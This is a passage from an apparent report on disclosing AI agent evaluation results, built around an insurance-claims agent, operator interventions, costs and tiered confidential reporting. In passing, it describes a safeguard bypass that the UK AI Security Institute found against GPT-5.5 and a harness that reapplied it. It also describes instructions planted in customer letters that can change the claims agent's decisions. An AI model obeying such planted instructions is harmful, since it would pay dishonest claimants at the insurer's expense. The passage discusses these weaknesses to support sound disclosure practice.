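The two cost figures differ because a company has to deal with the cases its agent gets wrong. Suppose computing costs $1 per case. With shipped support, the 200 cases cost $200 and 144 of them end correctly, which comes to $1.39 per correct case. The demonstration also used 30 hours of staff time to prepare documents and 18 hours of the operator's time. At $40 an hour, that labor brings its total to $2,120, or $11.28 for each of its 188 correct cases. By this measure, the product appears to cost about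 an eighth as much as the demonstration.

Including the cost of mistakes reverses the comparison. If each wrong decision costs $100 to fix, the product's 56 mistakes add $5,600 and the demonstration's 12 add $1,200. Each correct case then costs about $40 with the product and $18 with the demonstration's support. Computing cost alone may be enough to judge what an attacker could afford, but a figure used to judge readiness has to include what failures cost the customer.

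### Rewriting the headline

Suppose the vendor's brochure says, "Our agent correctly settles 94% of insurance claims." The evidence allows this instead:

> In a test on 200 past household claims, the product settled 72% correctly. It settled 94% correctly when staff prepared the documents by hand and an operator stepped in on 40 claims.

The revised version gives the product's own result first, because the quiz experiments suggest that people allow for an advantage better when they know about it beforehand. It limits the claim to household cases, since the vendor tested no others, and uses the past tense because the result applies to one version of the agent. The vendor may still advertise the 94% if the same sentence mentions the help.

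A shorter version would be "72% as shipped, 94% with an operator and hand-prepared documents." Neither version should include a claim that the agent is ready. Anyone considering full use also needs to know about the five large overpayments that the operator stopped.

### Trade secrets and help for attackers

Most of the form requires no technical secrets. A competitor learns little about a vendor's prompts from knowing that an operator stepped in on 40 of 200 cases. A vendor may still object that its scaffold is its main commercial advantage and that a detailed report would help competitors copy it. Robotaxi companies made a similar argument when they refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars.

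McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers disclose sensitive details confidentially to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Under STREAM, a developer that takes these steps doesn't lose marks for omitting the details from the report. OpenAI's list also makes an exception for security and confidentiality, but doesn't require these steps.

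Confidential disclosure works only if readers have reason to trust the assessor. A firm that hopes for more work from the vendor may be reluctant to criticize it. Hollek and colleagues say that in a formal audit, the organization running the evaluation must be separate from the one whose system is being tested. The assessor's statement should also be specific. A buyer learns much more from "We checked the logs and counted 40 interventions" than from "we reviewed the method."

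If a vendor refuses to reveal its intervention rate even to an assessor, buyers shouldn't treat its score as evidence of readiness. If people might have helped with any of the cases, a system that succeeded 94% of the time with help could have any success rate without it, including zero.

Misuse is a stronger reason for withholding details. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on all the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI supplied. The institute then built a harness that preserved and reapplied the method over a long exchange. Publishing that harness in full would give attackers a working tool. The claims agent raises the same problem on a smaller scale, since dishonest customers could use the exact wording of a letter that fools it.

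A report can describe such a weakness without giving instructions for exploiting it. In a sample entry, McCaslin and colleagues black out the name of a pathogen and the laboratory steps but leave enough of the question to show what kind of task it is. They also state that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty. Similarly, the claims vendor could disclose that instructions in letters can change a decision but keep the letters confidential.

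The vendor could therefore report in three tiers:

| Reader | What the reader receives |
|---|---|
| The public | The claim, results with full and shipped support, intervention rate, number of attempts, lapse date |
| A buyer bound by a confidentiality agreement | The whole form, with rates for each triggering condition |
| An independent assessor | Prompts, scaffold code, complete logs, working attacks |

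Full logs help an assessor because they record failures that a score doesn't show. In the tests that Princeton University describes, logs from a simulated customer-service benchmark showed that wrong charges and refunds were every model's most common violation. An insurer would want to know this about an agent that pays customers.

Some attackers may learn even from the public tier that letters are worth trying, but many would try them anyway, and buyers can't protect themselves against a weakness they don't know about. If the vendor can fix the problem quickly, it could tell its customers immediately and the public after the fix.

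### Cost and constant change

Completing the form also takes time and money. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to their own criteria and found that many needed only a few sentences. Running extra tests costs more than writing, but a readiness claim needs only one extra configuration, the product as shipped. For the claims agent, that requires 200 more runs at $1 each, plus staff time to check the decisions.

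Long, expensive demonstrations, such as the App Store run and the C compiler, are harder to repeat. Researchers who can't afford a second run can report performance with shipped support as "not tested". This adds no expense, and readers learn that the result is evidence of what an agent can do but provides little evidence about readiness. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice.

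The effort put into reporting should also depend on how people will use the result. A short promotional video needs only the number of attempts, the number of interventions and a list of the help that customers won't have. A company about to let an agent spend its money should ask for the whole form, and one whose agent could injure people should also ask for an independent assessor.

Scaffolds that change within weeks are a harder problem. Suppose the vendor updates the claims agent every two weeks and each update invalidates the previous result. The 3,000 cases needed to support the limit on serious overpayments take eight working days, so the insurer could use each version for only two working days before the next one arrived.

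After a minor change, the vendor could rerun the known triggering conditions and a fresh sample of 200 original cases. This would probably detect a large drop in accuracy, but 200 cases are far too few to show that serious overpayments remain within the limit.

For high-stakes uses, it is better to change the product less often. The vendor could keep a tested version in service for three months while it develops the next one. After the eight days of testing, the insurer would have more than 50 working days of use. The insurer would get improvements later and would still need urgent security fixes. If the vendor can't keep a version stable because its own supplier changes the model without notice, it should say so in the lapse field.

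Results that support a capability claim stay valid longer than results that support a readiness claim, because a new scaffold can't undo an earlier success. A readiness result applies to a particular system in a particular job. Xue and colleagues likewise say that their deployment profiles don't transfer to a different workflow and aren't meant to.

A vendor could also complete the form without revealing much. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this in STREAM by replacing vague questions with specific ones, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. A vendor can answer "Was there human oversight?" with a simple yes, but "In how many of the 200 cases did a person change what the agent did or let it continue?" requires a number. They also had five people score two reports with a near-final draft, then clarified the wording. The insurer could similarly ask two employees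 to count the interventions in the same logs. If one finds 40 and the other finds 25, the definition of an intervention needs to be clarified before anyone relies on the count.
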